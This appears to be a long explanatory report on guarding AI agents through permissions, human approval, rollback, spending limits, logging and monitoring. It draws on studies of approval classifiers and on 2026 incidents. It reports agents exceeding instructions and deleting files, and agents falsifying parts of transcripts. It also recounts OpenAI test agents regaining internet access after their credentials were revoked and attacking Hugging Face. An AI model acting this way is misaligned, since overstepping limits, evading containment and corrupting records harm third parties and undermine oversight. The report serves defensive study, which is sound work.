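A task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) shows that two permissions can each be just enough for a task, though neither contains the other. Suppose the company's database can give the refund agent either all of one customer's orders or all orders for kettles. The agent could find the order for the broken kettle with either permission, so advice to start with the minimum doesn't help the builder choose. The builder has to compare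 the harm each permission could allow. Access to one customer's orders is probably the better choice, because a leak would affect only that customer.

Builders can reduce the problem by splitting the work between agents. Zhang and colleagues propose a permanent agent that keeps the user's personal details and never deals with outside services. For each task, it starts a temporary agent with only the data the task requires, and the system deletes that agent afterwards. An attack on the temporary agent can't carry over into the next task. However, a separate component still has to decide which data each task needs, and it can get that wrong.

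### Limiting the effect instead of the wording

An agent can often reach the same result in several ways, so a rule that recognises only one of them is weak. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss agents that operate a web browser with clicks and keystrokes. A rule against clicking a button marked "Delete" fails if the agent uses the keyboard or the website renames the button. In either case, the browser must send a request to the website's server before anything changes there. ceLLMate, a system they describe, applies its rules to those requests, which the website's developers help it interpret. The command filters in Zhong and colleagues' accident reports failed for the same reason as the rule about the button.

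The price rule for refunds has this weakness too if it looks only at the latest request, because it then lets a repeated $40 refund through. The rule should instead limit the total refunded on each order:

> refunds already paid on the order + new refund ≤ price paid

This version stops the $4,000 refund and the repeated one, even if the agent uses a different tool or splits the money into smaller payments. It works only if it covers every way the agent can pay a customer. The program enforcing it also needs a record of payments and prices that the agent can't change, so the agent's database login should be read-only.

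Some effects are much harder to check. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an email that passes every format check but contains customer data from a different task. No simple rule would detect that. When a program can't check an effect, the company has to withhold the permission, accept the risk or ask a person to review the action before the agent takes it.

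## Placing human checkpoints where they catch errors

A person who reviews an action before it happens can notice problems that no rule covers. But at some checkpoints, the reviewer just clicks "approve" a hundred times a day. Whether reviewers catch errors depends largely on what the company gives them to work with.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs to see the facts that decide the case. If the mail-order company's reviewer sees only "refund $4,000, kettle arrived broken", the amount looks odd but might be right for a hotel that ordered a hundred kettles. Showing the $40 price beside the refund makes the error obvious. The price has to come from the order record, not from the agent's summary.

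An approver often can't tell from a command's text whether it is safe to run. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files. The command runs instructions stored in a project file, so in one project it deletes only the build files, while in another it also deletes the source code. The paper's system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated container without network access. It then gives the approver a short report of what changed and restores the old state if the approver rejects the command.

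Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems, most of which judged only text. Caper blocked 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool. The approver was a language model, so the experiment shows that having the right facts helps, but not that a busy person would read them.

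Reviewers also need enough time, and how much depends on the question. Comparing two prices takes a few seconds, while judging from a photo whether a kettle broke in the post takes longer. They need to understand what they are checking, too. Someone in accounts can tell that $4,000 is too much for a kettle but probably can't tell whether a database command is safe.

Reviewers must also have the authority to refuse, which Michigan's collections staff lacked. At the mail-order company, a target for refunds handled per hour would discourage the reviewer from refusing, because refusing takes longer than approving. If nobody answers a request, the refund should wait, because a checkpoint that approves automatically after ten minutes offers no protection when nobody is there to review it.

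Finally, the requests have to be few enough for the reviewer to read each one. This is probably the hardest condition to maintain because every new use of the agent adds requests.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

*Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestions even when the evidence contradicts them. Unlike approval fatigue, which builds up over many requests, automation bias can affect a reviewer on the first request of the day, so reducing the number of requests only partly solves the problem. The company could also show the reviewer the complaint and the order, ask what refund is due, and only then reveal the agent's figure. This takes longer, so it suits a short queue.

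In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many users of its coding agent, Claude Code. In this mode, a second model, called a classifier, allows or blocks each action, which replaces most of the permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had approved 97% of those prompts.

If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve 97, so that rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The settings people chose are more informative. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

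Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may well explain the decline, but it can't easily explain why they approved about 83% early on. Automation bias could be one reason. They could also have been less careful because the code wasn't theirs and nothing they cared about was at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual.

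These testers would also have added little as a second check. They blocked six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The test also used clearly dangerous commands, which favours a classifier designed to recognise them. Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

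Reviewers catch more threats when they expect them. Kelly's *AI Agent Permissions* describes a browser game by Alex Wauters in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Across 409,000 decisions, players missed about one threat in three, a much smaller share than Anthropic's testers missed. But about a third of the commands were threats and players knew to look for them, so there is little reason to expect the same performance from an employee who sees one dangerous command a month.

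The miss rates for each type of command are more useful than the average. According to Kelly, players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 35.0% of those that went beyond the task, for example by reading a file of passwords. The command they missed most often ran a script by name, and the harmful part was inside the script. These figures are second-hand, and Kelly's company sells a product for managing approvals, but the figures fit Wu and colleagues' finding that the text of a command is a poor guide to its effects.

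### An independent test of the classifier

The classifier did much worse in a test by outsiders. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but often left the exact target, scope or risk unclear. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 would have affected things the user had not authorised it to change, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81%).

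In one type of task, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", and the agent tries to cancel a job for ticket 4819. A classifier that flags dangerous kinds of commands will probably miss this error, because the command looks like any other cancellation except for the wrong number.

The classifier also lacks some of the facts it needs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning or the tools' output. Anthropic removes these so that neither the agent nor a planted instruction can lead the classifier to approve an action. So if a tool returns a list of jobs showing that one belongs to a colleague, the classifier does not see that list.

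Part of the 81% comes from actions that the classifier never examined. Auto mode lets the agent edit project files without a check, on the grounds that the user can review those edits later. When the program for cancelling jobs was missing, the agent sometimes cancelled jobs by editing the file that listed them. Such edits account for 51 of the 115 missed actions. Of the 91 unauthorised actions that the classifier did examine, it allowed 64 (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of 69 legitimate actions.

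The two results can both be right because they concern different kinds of danger. Anthropic measured how often the classifier stops commands that almost anyone reading them would call dangerous, while Ji and colleagues measured how often the whole system stops ordinary commands aimed at the wrong thing. Ji and colleagues stress this difference and do not claim to refute Anthropic's figures. If a company's dangerous actions were split evenly between the two kinds, and both rates applied, auto mode would stop about 54% of them.

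An earlier test by Anthropic suggests the same weakness. The classifier missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent overstepped during real work. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, asking an agent to clean up a proposed code change does not give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

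In April 2026, Ji and colleagues ran each request once, on one model, with simulated tools. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public, so the current version may do better. They also didn't test people, so their result can't show that a human reviewer would have caught more. The user who asked about ticket 4812 might well notice the wrong number, but a colleague working through a queue of requests probably wouldn't.

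Agents from other suppliers also overstep vague instructions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested several agents and models on 69 families of routine operations tasks, such as deleting old branches and revoking access. It found that the agents consistently acted on the wrong target or went beyond what the user meant.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its own testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they were clicking through routine prompts, which is very different from reviewing two database changes a week. A company using Claude Code has to set up that review deliberately. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, so anyone who relied on the old prompts as a checkpoint now has to switch them back on.

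### Choosing which refunds a person sees

The mail-order company could have someone approve every refund. Reviewing 2,000 refunds a day at 30 seconds each would take 16.7 hours, more than two full-time jobs, and only one refund in 200 is wrong.

Suppose instead that only refunds above $200 need a person's approval, and that 3% of refunds are legitimately above that amount. The reviewer then sees 70 refunds a day, made up of 60 legitimate ones and the ten $4,000 errors.

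| | Every refund | Refunds above $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a day | 2,000 | 70 |
| Time at 30 seconds each | 16.7 hours | 35 minutes |
| Wrong refunds among them | 10, or one in 200 | 10, or one in 7 |

Reviewing everything would save more than it costs, so the cost of reviewers' time isn't the main reason to prefer the shorter queue. At $30 an hour, the review costs $500 a day, while daily losses from errors are $39,600. Even reviewers who caught only 13.6% of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did, would save about $5,400 a day.

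The shorter queue is better because the reviewer is more likely to stay alert. A reviewer who catches nine in ten errors saves $35,640 a day for $17.50 of work. Reviewers checking all 2,000 refunds would have to catch more than 91% of the errors to match that, while looking at 199 correct refunds for every wrong one.

The nine-in-ten rate is an assumption, which the company can test with Anthropic's method. It could occasionally add a false $4,000 refund to the queue, with the payment disabled, and record whether the reviewer stops it. If the reviewer stops 18 of 20, the true rate is probably between 70% and 97%. That range is wide, but the test would still reveal a reviewer who approves everything. The false refunds may also help the reviewer stay attentive, because they make errors less rare.

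A $200 limit catches the cents error for anything that costs more than $2, because the error multiplies the price by 100. It doesn't catch a $40 refund to a customer who was never owed one, and an attacker who learns about the limit will ask for $199. An automatic price check would catch the cents error without a reviewer, so the company could use the 35 minutes of review time for cases that need judgement, such as a customer reporting a third broken kettle in a month.

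The queue will also grow with the business. A reviewer with one hour a day can handle 120 cases at 30 seconds each. If the number of refunds triples and the rates stay the same, 210 cases arrive each day, and after five days 450 customers are waiting. The reviewer can avoid the backlog by spending only 17 seconds on each case. Managers might not notice the shorter reviews, though they would notice a backlog.

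### When the work outgrows the reviewers

A software company had a similar experience with its code reviews. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of *pull requests* each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

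The company reached its goal after ten months. By then the total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many to review. The typical pull request was also longer, at 61 changed lines instead of 35.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
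| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

While the total number of pull requests tripled, the number with a written human comment rose by roughly two-thirds, about as fast as the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. By these figures, the number of pull requests with no human reviewer grew about ninefold. It seems that each reviewer could give real attention to only a limited number of changes, and the rest got a quick approval or no human review at all.

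A careful reviewer may still approve a good change without comment. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This could mean that the automated reviews were good enough, or that human reviews of routine changes had never caught much. But these measures miss security holes and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain, so He and colleagues don't rule out harm to quality.

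The evidence comes from a single company with generous AI budgets, and developers were not randomly assigned to use AI. Still, the company measured success by the number of completed pull requests, which did not reveal any of the changes in review. He and his colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes can go in without human approval, and track the code that people no longer read. For the mail-order company, this would mean recording how long the reviewer spends on each refund and how many they refuse.

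### Approving actions, plans or results

The company also has to decide when to involve a person. Suppose a developer asks an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a code project. The agent could ask before each deletion, present a list of branches before it starts, or prepare all the deletions and show the outcome before making them permanent.

| What the person approves | What they can judge well | What they are likely to miss | Where it fits best |
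|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | One exact command or payment | Harm that comes from several steps together, and almost anything once requests pile up | Rare actions that nobody can undo |
| The whole plan | The aim, the scope and the list of targets | Steps that the agent changes or adds later | Long tasks with vague instructions |
| The final result | What the agent actually changed | Messages or payments that went out along the way, and small errors in a large result | Work that stays a draft until someone approves it |

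Claude Code's users rejected 3% of single permission requests but 39% of the plans it presented. The 39% suggests that people read plans and are willing to disagree with them, but it doesn't measure how many errors they caught, because a user may reject a plan just to get a different design. Reviewing a plan also lets the user clear up the kind of ambiguity that Ji and colleagues tested. A developer who didn't say whose branches to delete would probably notice a colleague's name on the plan's list.

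Approving a plan protects the company only if the agent follows it. The plan should therefore list the exact branches to delete, because the harness cannot enforce an instruction as vague as "remove stale branches." The harness should then refuse to delete any branch that is not on the list.

Reviewing final results usually interrupts people least, and software companies already do it with pull requests. This works because a code change normally doesn't affect customers until someone accepts it. It wouldn't work for refunds unless the company held the money until the review. Reviewing the refund agent's plans would also help little, since it does the same thing every time, so the best option is to have a person approve each large refund.

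Asking for approval more often isn't always safer. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, a user who never tired stopped all harm but left some work unfinished. A real person who has to approve 60 deletions one by one, however, may read the first few and click through the rest. One list of 60 names would probably get more attention.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require makers of *high-risk* systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include AI used in hiring, assessing people's credit and deciding who receives public benefits. The oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

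Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot signs that it isn't working properly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system. The article explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough, since the players in Wauters' game knew what they were looking for and still missed a third of the threats.

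The strictest rule concerns systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have each confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles cover most of what a reviewer needs, but neither limits how many cases one person may handle or sets how many errors a reviewer should catch. A company could meet every listed requirement on paper while giving its reviewer five seconds per case.

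These duties were due to start applying in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Software like Michigan's fraud system serves one of the listed purposes, but it might still fall outside the Act because the Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. Refunding kettles isn't a listed purpose. If the mail-order company also used its agent to decide which customers may buy on credit, Article 14 would probably apply to that decision from December 2027.

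## Making actions reversible and limiting their size

Some errors will get past every reviewer and automatic check. The harm they cause then depends on whether the company can undo them and on how much the agent can do before someone steps in.

### Three kinds of action

A builder can sort an agent's actions by what it takes to undo them:

| Kind | Examples | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Editing a file whose earlier version still exists | Let the agent act, keep the old version and review the result |
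| Reversible at a cost | Booking a hotel that charges for cancellation, deleting a database that has a backup | Delay the final step and practise the recovery |
| Irreversible | Leaking a password, sending an email or a payment | Check before the action and limit its size |

The same action can belong in different rows. Deleting a file is easy to undo if another copy exists and impossible if not. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts an action as reversible only if the agent's own software can restore the earlier state without outside help. By that rule, a refund is irreversible because the money comes back only if the customer returns it.

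Irreversible actions can be common for a particular agent even if they are rare overall. The refund agent makes two calls for each request, one to look up the order and one to send the money, so half of its calls are irreversible. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of about a million sampled tool calls appeared irreversible, but nearly half of the sample came from software development, where an agent mostly reads and edits files. The figure is also uncertain because Anthropic's own model classified the calls, with little information about what customers' systems did next.

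### Staging file changes with YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a safeguard for changes to files, and presented it at the operating-systems conference SOSP 2026. They based its design on their set of 290 reports of agents misusing files. Models contributed to the misuse in 168 reports and harnesses in 218. Users who approved actions too readily or had switched off the approval prompts contributed in 105. Many reports involved more than one of these factors.

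In 77 reports, a rule covered the harness's own file tools, but the agent could do the same thing with a shell command. In 28, the harness lost the user's instruction when it shortened a long session. Among the reports with actual or demonstrated harm, 42% involved files outside the project folder, which the usual version history doesn't cover. Zhong and colleagues therefore put the safeguard in the filesystem, the part of the operating system that every file change must pass through.

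YoloFS combines three mechanisms:

- **Staging.** When the agent changes a file, YoloFS stores the change separately. The agent sees the new version, but the real file stays as it was until the user commits the change. The agent can't commit anything itself.
- **Snapshots.** After each command, YoloFS saves the current state and lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier state, and can also reverse that return if it was a mistake.
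- **Permission requests.** Nobody can undo the reading of a secret. If a program tries to open a sensitive file, such as a login key in the user's home directory, YoloFS stops it and asks the user. If nobody answers, it refuses.

The team tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. One formatting tool also deleted two documents. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 projects and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code detected and undid the damage in 8 projects. In the other 3, it treated the damage as part of the job. One deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, which the agent treated as normal. The real files were still intact, so a user could have rejected the change.

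The experiment didn't test whether a user would have done so. Someone who reads a list of changes at the end of a long session may accept the deletion for the same reason the agent did. With only 11 tasks, the agent's true success rate on similar ones could be from about 39% to 94%. The projects also had 10 to 41 lines of code, and a missing file is much easier to notice there than in a large product.

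On 112 routine tasks, each a single file operation, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, it needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9, not counting the final review that YoloFS adds. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 and completed every task, so YoloFS isn't the only way to keep interruptions rare. In a test based on work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS ran about as fast as an ordinary filesystem, except that it took an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

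YoloFS protects only files that the agent reaches through the user's own computer. It can't stage a request to a remote service, so it could not have restored PocketOS's database. It might have prompted the user before the agent opened the file with the token, if that file was outside the project folder. It also can't take back a secret that the agent has already read with permission. It would do almost nothing to limit the refund agent's damage, which happens at the payment service.

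### How restoring a snapshot can cause new damage

Restoring a snapshot returns everything to an earlier moment, which also erases any legitimate changes made since. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested this with 300 tasks that required undoing a bad change while keeping a legitimate one made after it. Restoring a full snapshot failed all 300 times because it erased both changes. If the mail-order company restored its order database to noon, it would lose the afternoon's orders. The company can avoid this by saving only the part that each change affects, provided it knows exactly what each change affected.

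Restoring a snapshot also can't undo actions in outside services. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob. The payment succeeds, but another service then crashes the agent, and the harness restores it to the moment before the transfer. The restored agent has no memory of the payment, so it creates a new reference number and pays again. The bank accepts both payments because their reference numbers differ.

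This happened in all 10 trials with a restored agent and in none of the 10 without a restore. The test used one fairly small model and a simulated bank, but the cause is general, because a model rarely writes exactly the same request twice. The hazard analysis for the refund agent required one payment per reference number. For that number to stay the same after a restore, the harness has to supply it, and could derive it from the customer's case number.

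Rewinding an agent can also let it reuse an approval. Suppose a manager approves one deletion, the agent carries it out, and someone then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval. In both of Zheng and colleagues' attempts, the agent could reuse the approval for a different customer's data when the service checked only that the approval was genuine. The service rejected every attempt when it kept its own list of used approvals.

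### Holding actions back and compensating for them

Few agent designs can undo anything. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) examined 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found some form of rollback in 27. Outside services also offer little help. According to *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), if an agent sends a payment by mistake, the software in charge has only a reference number that prevents duplicates and a *compensation*, a second action that offsets the first.

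Compensation comes from database research. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces the idea to the saga pattern of 1987, in which a long job is split into small steps and each step has a matching action that reverses it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an AI travel agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. The system makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them, perhaps for a fee, but holds the email until everything else has succeeded. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other bookings in reverse order and discards the email.

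In a test with 1,000 emails, Atomix held back all 500 that should not go out and released all 500 that should. That result depends on someone having classified each tool correctly. If the company wrongly lists its email tool as reversible, emails go out immediately. Holding actions back also can't ensure that a group of actions either all succeed or all fail. If Atomix releases two payments and the second fails, the first has already gone out.

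*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensating action can fail too, and that an error message doesn't prove that nothing happened. If the mail-order company tried to take back a refund that had never gone out, it would be charging a customer to whom it owed money. The harness should therefore check the payment service's records before it repeats or reverses anything. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that recovery is harder when several agents work at once, because one agent may already have acted on what another is trying to reverse.

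Holding refunds until the evening would let someone check the day's refunds together instead of one at a time. If ten $40 refunds were entered as $4,000 because cents were read as dollars, the day's total would be $119,600 instead of the usual $80,000. Sorting the refunds by size would put those ten near the top. If nobody checks, the hold delays 2,000 customers' refunds without catching any errors.

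### Delayed deletion at Railway

At the time of the PocketOS accident, Railway waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested in its dashboard, but did not delay those requested through its API, the interface that programs use. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, another customer reported losing a volume that was deleted without the delay on 13 April 2026, eleven days before the accident, and a Railway employee confirmed that the delay applied only to the dashboard. After the accident, Railway extended the delay to its API and, as Abdelwahab reports, began delaying the deletion of backups.

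Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes how the dashboard delayed deleting a volume. The system schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and emails the administrators. If someone cancels, it restores the volume; otherwise it permanently deletes the data. The simplified code he published, however, deletes the volume immediately if the request lacks the setting that asks for a delay. It would be safer to delay every deletion unless a person has explicitly asked for an immediate one.

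The delay helps only if someone reads the email in time. PocketOS's volume disappeared on a Friday, so a 48-hour delay would have expired over the weekend, and anyone who first noticed on Monday would have been too late. A company that closes at weekends needs a delay of at least four days. The delay also doesn't cover commands that only empty the database.

Delayed deletion can also confuse or obstruct users. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the user meirelon kept repeating a deletion that had already worked, because the volume still appeared in the list. An agent in that position might try a more powerful tool. *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* describes a user who could not reinstall a service because the deleted volume still counted towards the storage limit. Complaints like these put pressure on a provider to offer a way around the delay, which an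 agent might then use.

### Backups that the agent can't reach

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent has no credential that can delete the backup. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer whose coding agent deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. The project's version history was on the same computer, and the agent destroyed that too. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that a law professor whose agent deleted a year of lecture notes got them back through the online storage service Dropbox.

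The mail-order company should remove the backup password from the settings file where the refund agent could find it. The nightly backup program can use an account that is allowed to add copies but not delete them. A person can hold a separate account for deleting old copies.

Backups can still fail for reasons unrelated to permissions. When a season of a Swedish television programme disappeared, the backup system had also failed, and Tom's Hardware reports that the team had to re-edit the season from the raw footage. Regular test restores would probably have revealed that fault. A backup can also be too old, like the three-month-old copy that PocketOS first restored, or too new. If a company keeps copies for 14 days and an agent has been corrupting addresses for 30 days, every copy contains errors.

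### Dry runs and gradual rollout

A dry run shows what an action would do without carrying it out. The mail-order company could give the agent a past day's requests with payments switched off and read the list of refunds it would have made. The $4,000 refunds would stand out, but the double refund after a slow confirmation would not appear, because there would be no confirmation to wait for.

A test copy may also be less separate from the live files than it looks. The developer in TechRadar's account had told the agent to work on copies, but the test folder contained 614 links to the live files. When the agent cleaned out the folder, the deletion followed those links. Running the agent from an account with no permission to change the live files would have prevented this.

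In a gradual rollout, the agent takes real actions, but only a few at first. If the refund agent starts with 5% of requests, it handles 100 a day and makes an error about every two days. Over six days, it has a 95% chance of making at least one error, and the expected loss is about $11,900. If it started with all requests, the expected loss would be $39,600 on the first day.

Someone has to check the refunds during those six days, or the company will expand the rollout without learning anything. The early requests also need to resemble the later ones. If the company starts with simple complaints from regular customers, it will learn little about difficult cases or attackers. A short rollout also provides almost no evidence about rare disasters, since an agent that deletes a database once a year will probably not do so in any given week.

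The same method works within a single large job. An agent that has to change 10,000 product prices can change 50, wait for someone to check them, and then continue.

### Limits on amount and rate

When the company can't undo an action, it can still limit how large the action is and how often it happens. A limit on total daily payments seems the obvious choice for the refund agent. Normal refunds come to $80,000 a day, so a limit of $96,000 leaves a margin of 20%. With the cents error, the agent pays out $119,600 a day. If the payments arrive evenly, it reaches the limit after this share of the day:

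> $96,000 ÷ $119,600 = 0.80

By then the company has lost about $31,800 of the $39,600 it would have lost without a limit. The limit also blocks about 390 legitimate refunds during the last fifth of the day.

A limit on each payment acts at the first error. The table uses the earlier $200 threshold for a person's approval, which also holds up 60 honest refunds a day. It assumes that the person rejects all ten errors and that the payment account holds $560,000:

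| Limit | Overpaid per day | Honest refunds held up | Most that could leave the account in a day without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $39,600 | 0 | $560,000 |
| $96,000 a day | About $31,800 | About 390 | $96,000 |
| $200 per payment | $0 | 60 | $560,000, in 2,800 payments |
| Both | $0 | 60 | $96,000 |

The daily limit is a poor defence against the cents error, but it is the only one in the table that stops an attacker or a faulty loop from emptying the account in small payments. The company should use both, and it would still need the price rule on the agent's arguments to catch errors below $200.

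The cents error would not trigger a limit on the number of refunds per hour, because the agent still makes the same number of payments. Rate limits suit actions that do damage by repetition. The coding agent in TechRadar's account removed about 55,550 files, but was supposed to remove only about 7,300 of them. A limit of 8,000 deletions per job would have saved at least 40,000 of the 48,218 live files. The limit would have had to count files rather than commands, since one command can delete a whole folder.

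A daily limit also has to change with the season. If refunds double after Christmas, legitimate payments alone reach the $96,000 limit 60% of the way through the day. The payment service also has to apply one limit to the whole account, because five refund agents with separate $96,000 limits could together pay out $480,000 a day.

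## Noticing a failure and stopping the system

The refund error costs the mail-order company $39,600 if someone notices it within a day, and $1,188,000 if nobody notices until the accounts department reconciles the payments after 30 days.

The difference comes from how the company looks for errors. Suppose a clerk checks one refund in 50 at random. If ten refunds a day are wrong, the clerk has an 18% chance each day of seeing at least one of them (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and so takes five and a half days on average to find an error.

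| How the company looks for errors | Typical time to discovery | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly reconciliation | 30 days | $1,188,000 |
| Random check of one refund in 50 | 5.5 days | About $216,000 |
| Comparing every refund with its order each evening | 1 day | $39,600 |
| Alert after any refund larger than its order | The first error | $3,960, plus about $1,650 for every hour until someone acts |

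The company needs to check the price after each payment as well as before it, in case the first check breaks or another program pays customers without going through it. An alert doesn't help until someone reads it, understands it and stops the agent, which can take much longer than raising the alert.

### What to record

For each tool call, the harness should record what the agent requested, which credential it used, who approved the call and what changed as a result. An entry for one of the wrong refunds might look like this:

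| Field | Entry | What it helps an investigator find |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Refund of $4,000 on one order | Other refunds with the same fault |
| Credential | The refund agent's payment key | Other programs that use the same key |
| Approval | None required | Whether a safeguard failed or never existed |
| Reported result | Payment accepted | Requests that the agent repeated after an error |
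| State afterwards | $4,000 paid, order price $40 | The error itself |

The state afterwards should come from the payment service and the order database. A tool's reply may only confirm that it accepted the request.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) tests how much a program can detect from such records. In its scheme, an agent's provider deposits money and pays the user if the records prove that the agent broke a promised rule. Each approval covers one exact call, so permission to send Alice a message doesn't let the agent change the message or send it to someone else.

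The program detected a violation in 63.6% of the 709 test runs that contained one. In many of the runs it missed, the user's consent was in the conversation, where the program couldn't reliably identify it. When the harness recorded consent and similar facts as separate, labelled entries, detection rose to 79.8%, while false alarms rose from 6.7% to 7.4%. These totals understate the improvement because most of the runs came from a benchmark that the team left unchanged. On customer-service tasks, detection rose from 16–19% to 58–63%, depending on the model. Language models supplied the labels for those tasks and agreed with human reviewers on 27 of 30 runs.

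The agent's own report can't replace these records, because agents often omit or deny harm and sometimes don't know they caused any. Agents may also interfere with the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the evaluated transcripts from the Hugging Face incident.

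The company should therefore store the records where the agent can't change them. Software from Hua and colleagues also makes later changes detectable. After each entry, it computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint of all the entries so far), signs it and sends it to the user. If anyone alters an earlier entry, the fingerprint no longer matches. The method adds less than 80 milliseconds per tool call, but it can't detect an entry that was false from the start.

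### Three late discoveries in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both learned in 2026 that their agents had entered other organisations' systems during tests. The dates show how long each discovery took:

| | Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Medicare (OpenAI) | Three organisations (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was wrongly connected | A test environment that could reach the internet through a shared internal service | A test agent that could reach non-public parts of a government website | Test machines with internet access that nobody had meant to leave on |
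| Intrusion began | 11 July | 18 June | April, for the earliest |
| Developer recognised it | 20 July | 11 August | 24 July |
| Developer told those affected | 20 July | 10 September | 27 July |
| Public learned of the developer's role | 21 July | 24 September | 30 July |

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and it had several chances to stop before the agents reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and the internet. The people who led the response in July did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

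On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the evaluation and the message board but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, the security team took the shared service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had regained internet access and started a new message board. About 700 agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation after another alert on 19 July, 22 days after the June alert.

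Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Such signals look clearer in hindsight, since security staff also deal with alerts that turn out to be harmless. But on 27 June the staff already knew that agents were using the shared service in a way nobody had intended, and pausing a test would have caused little disruption.

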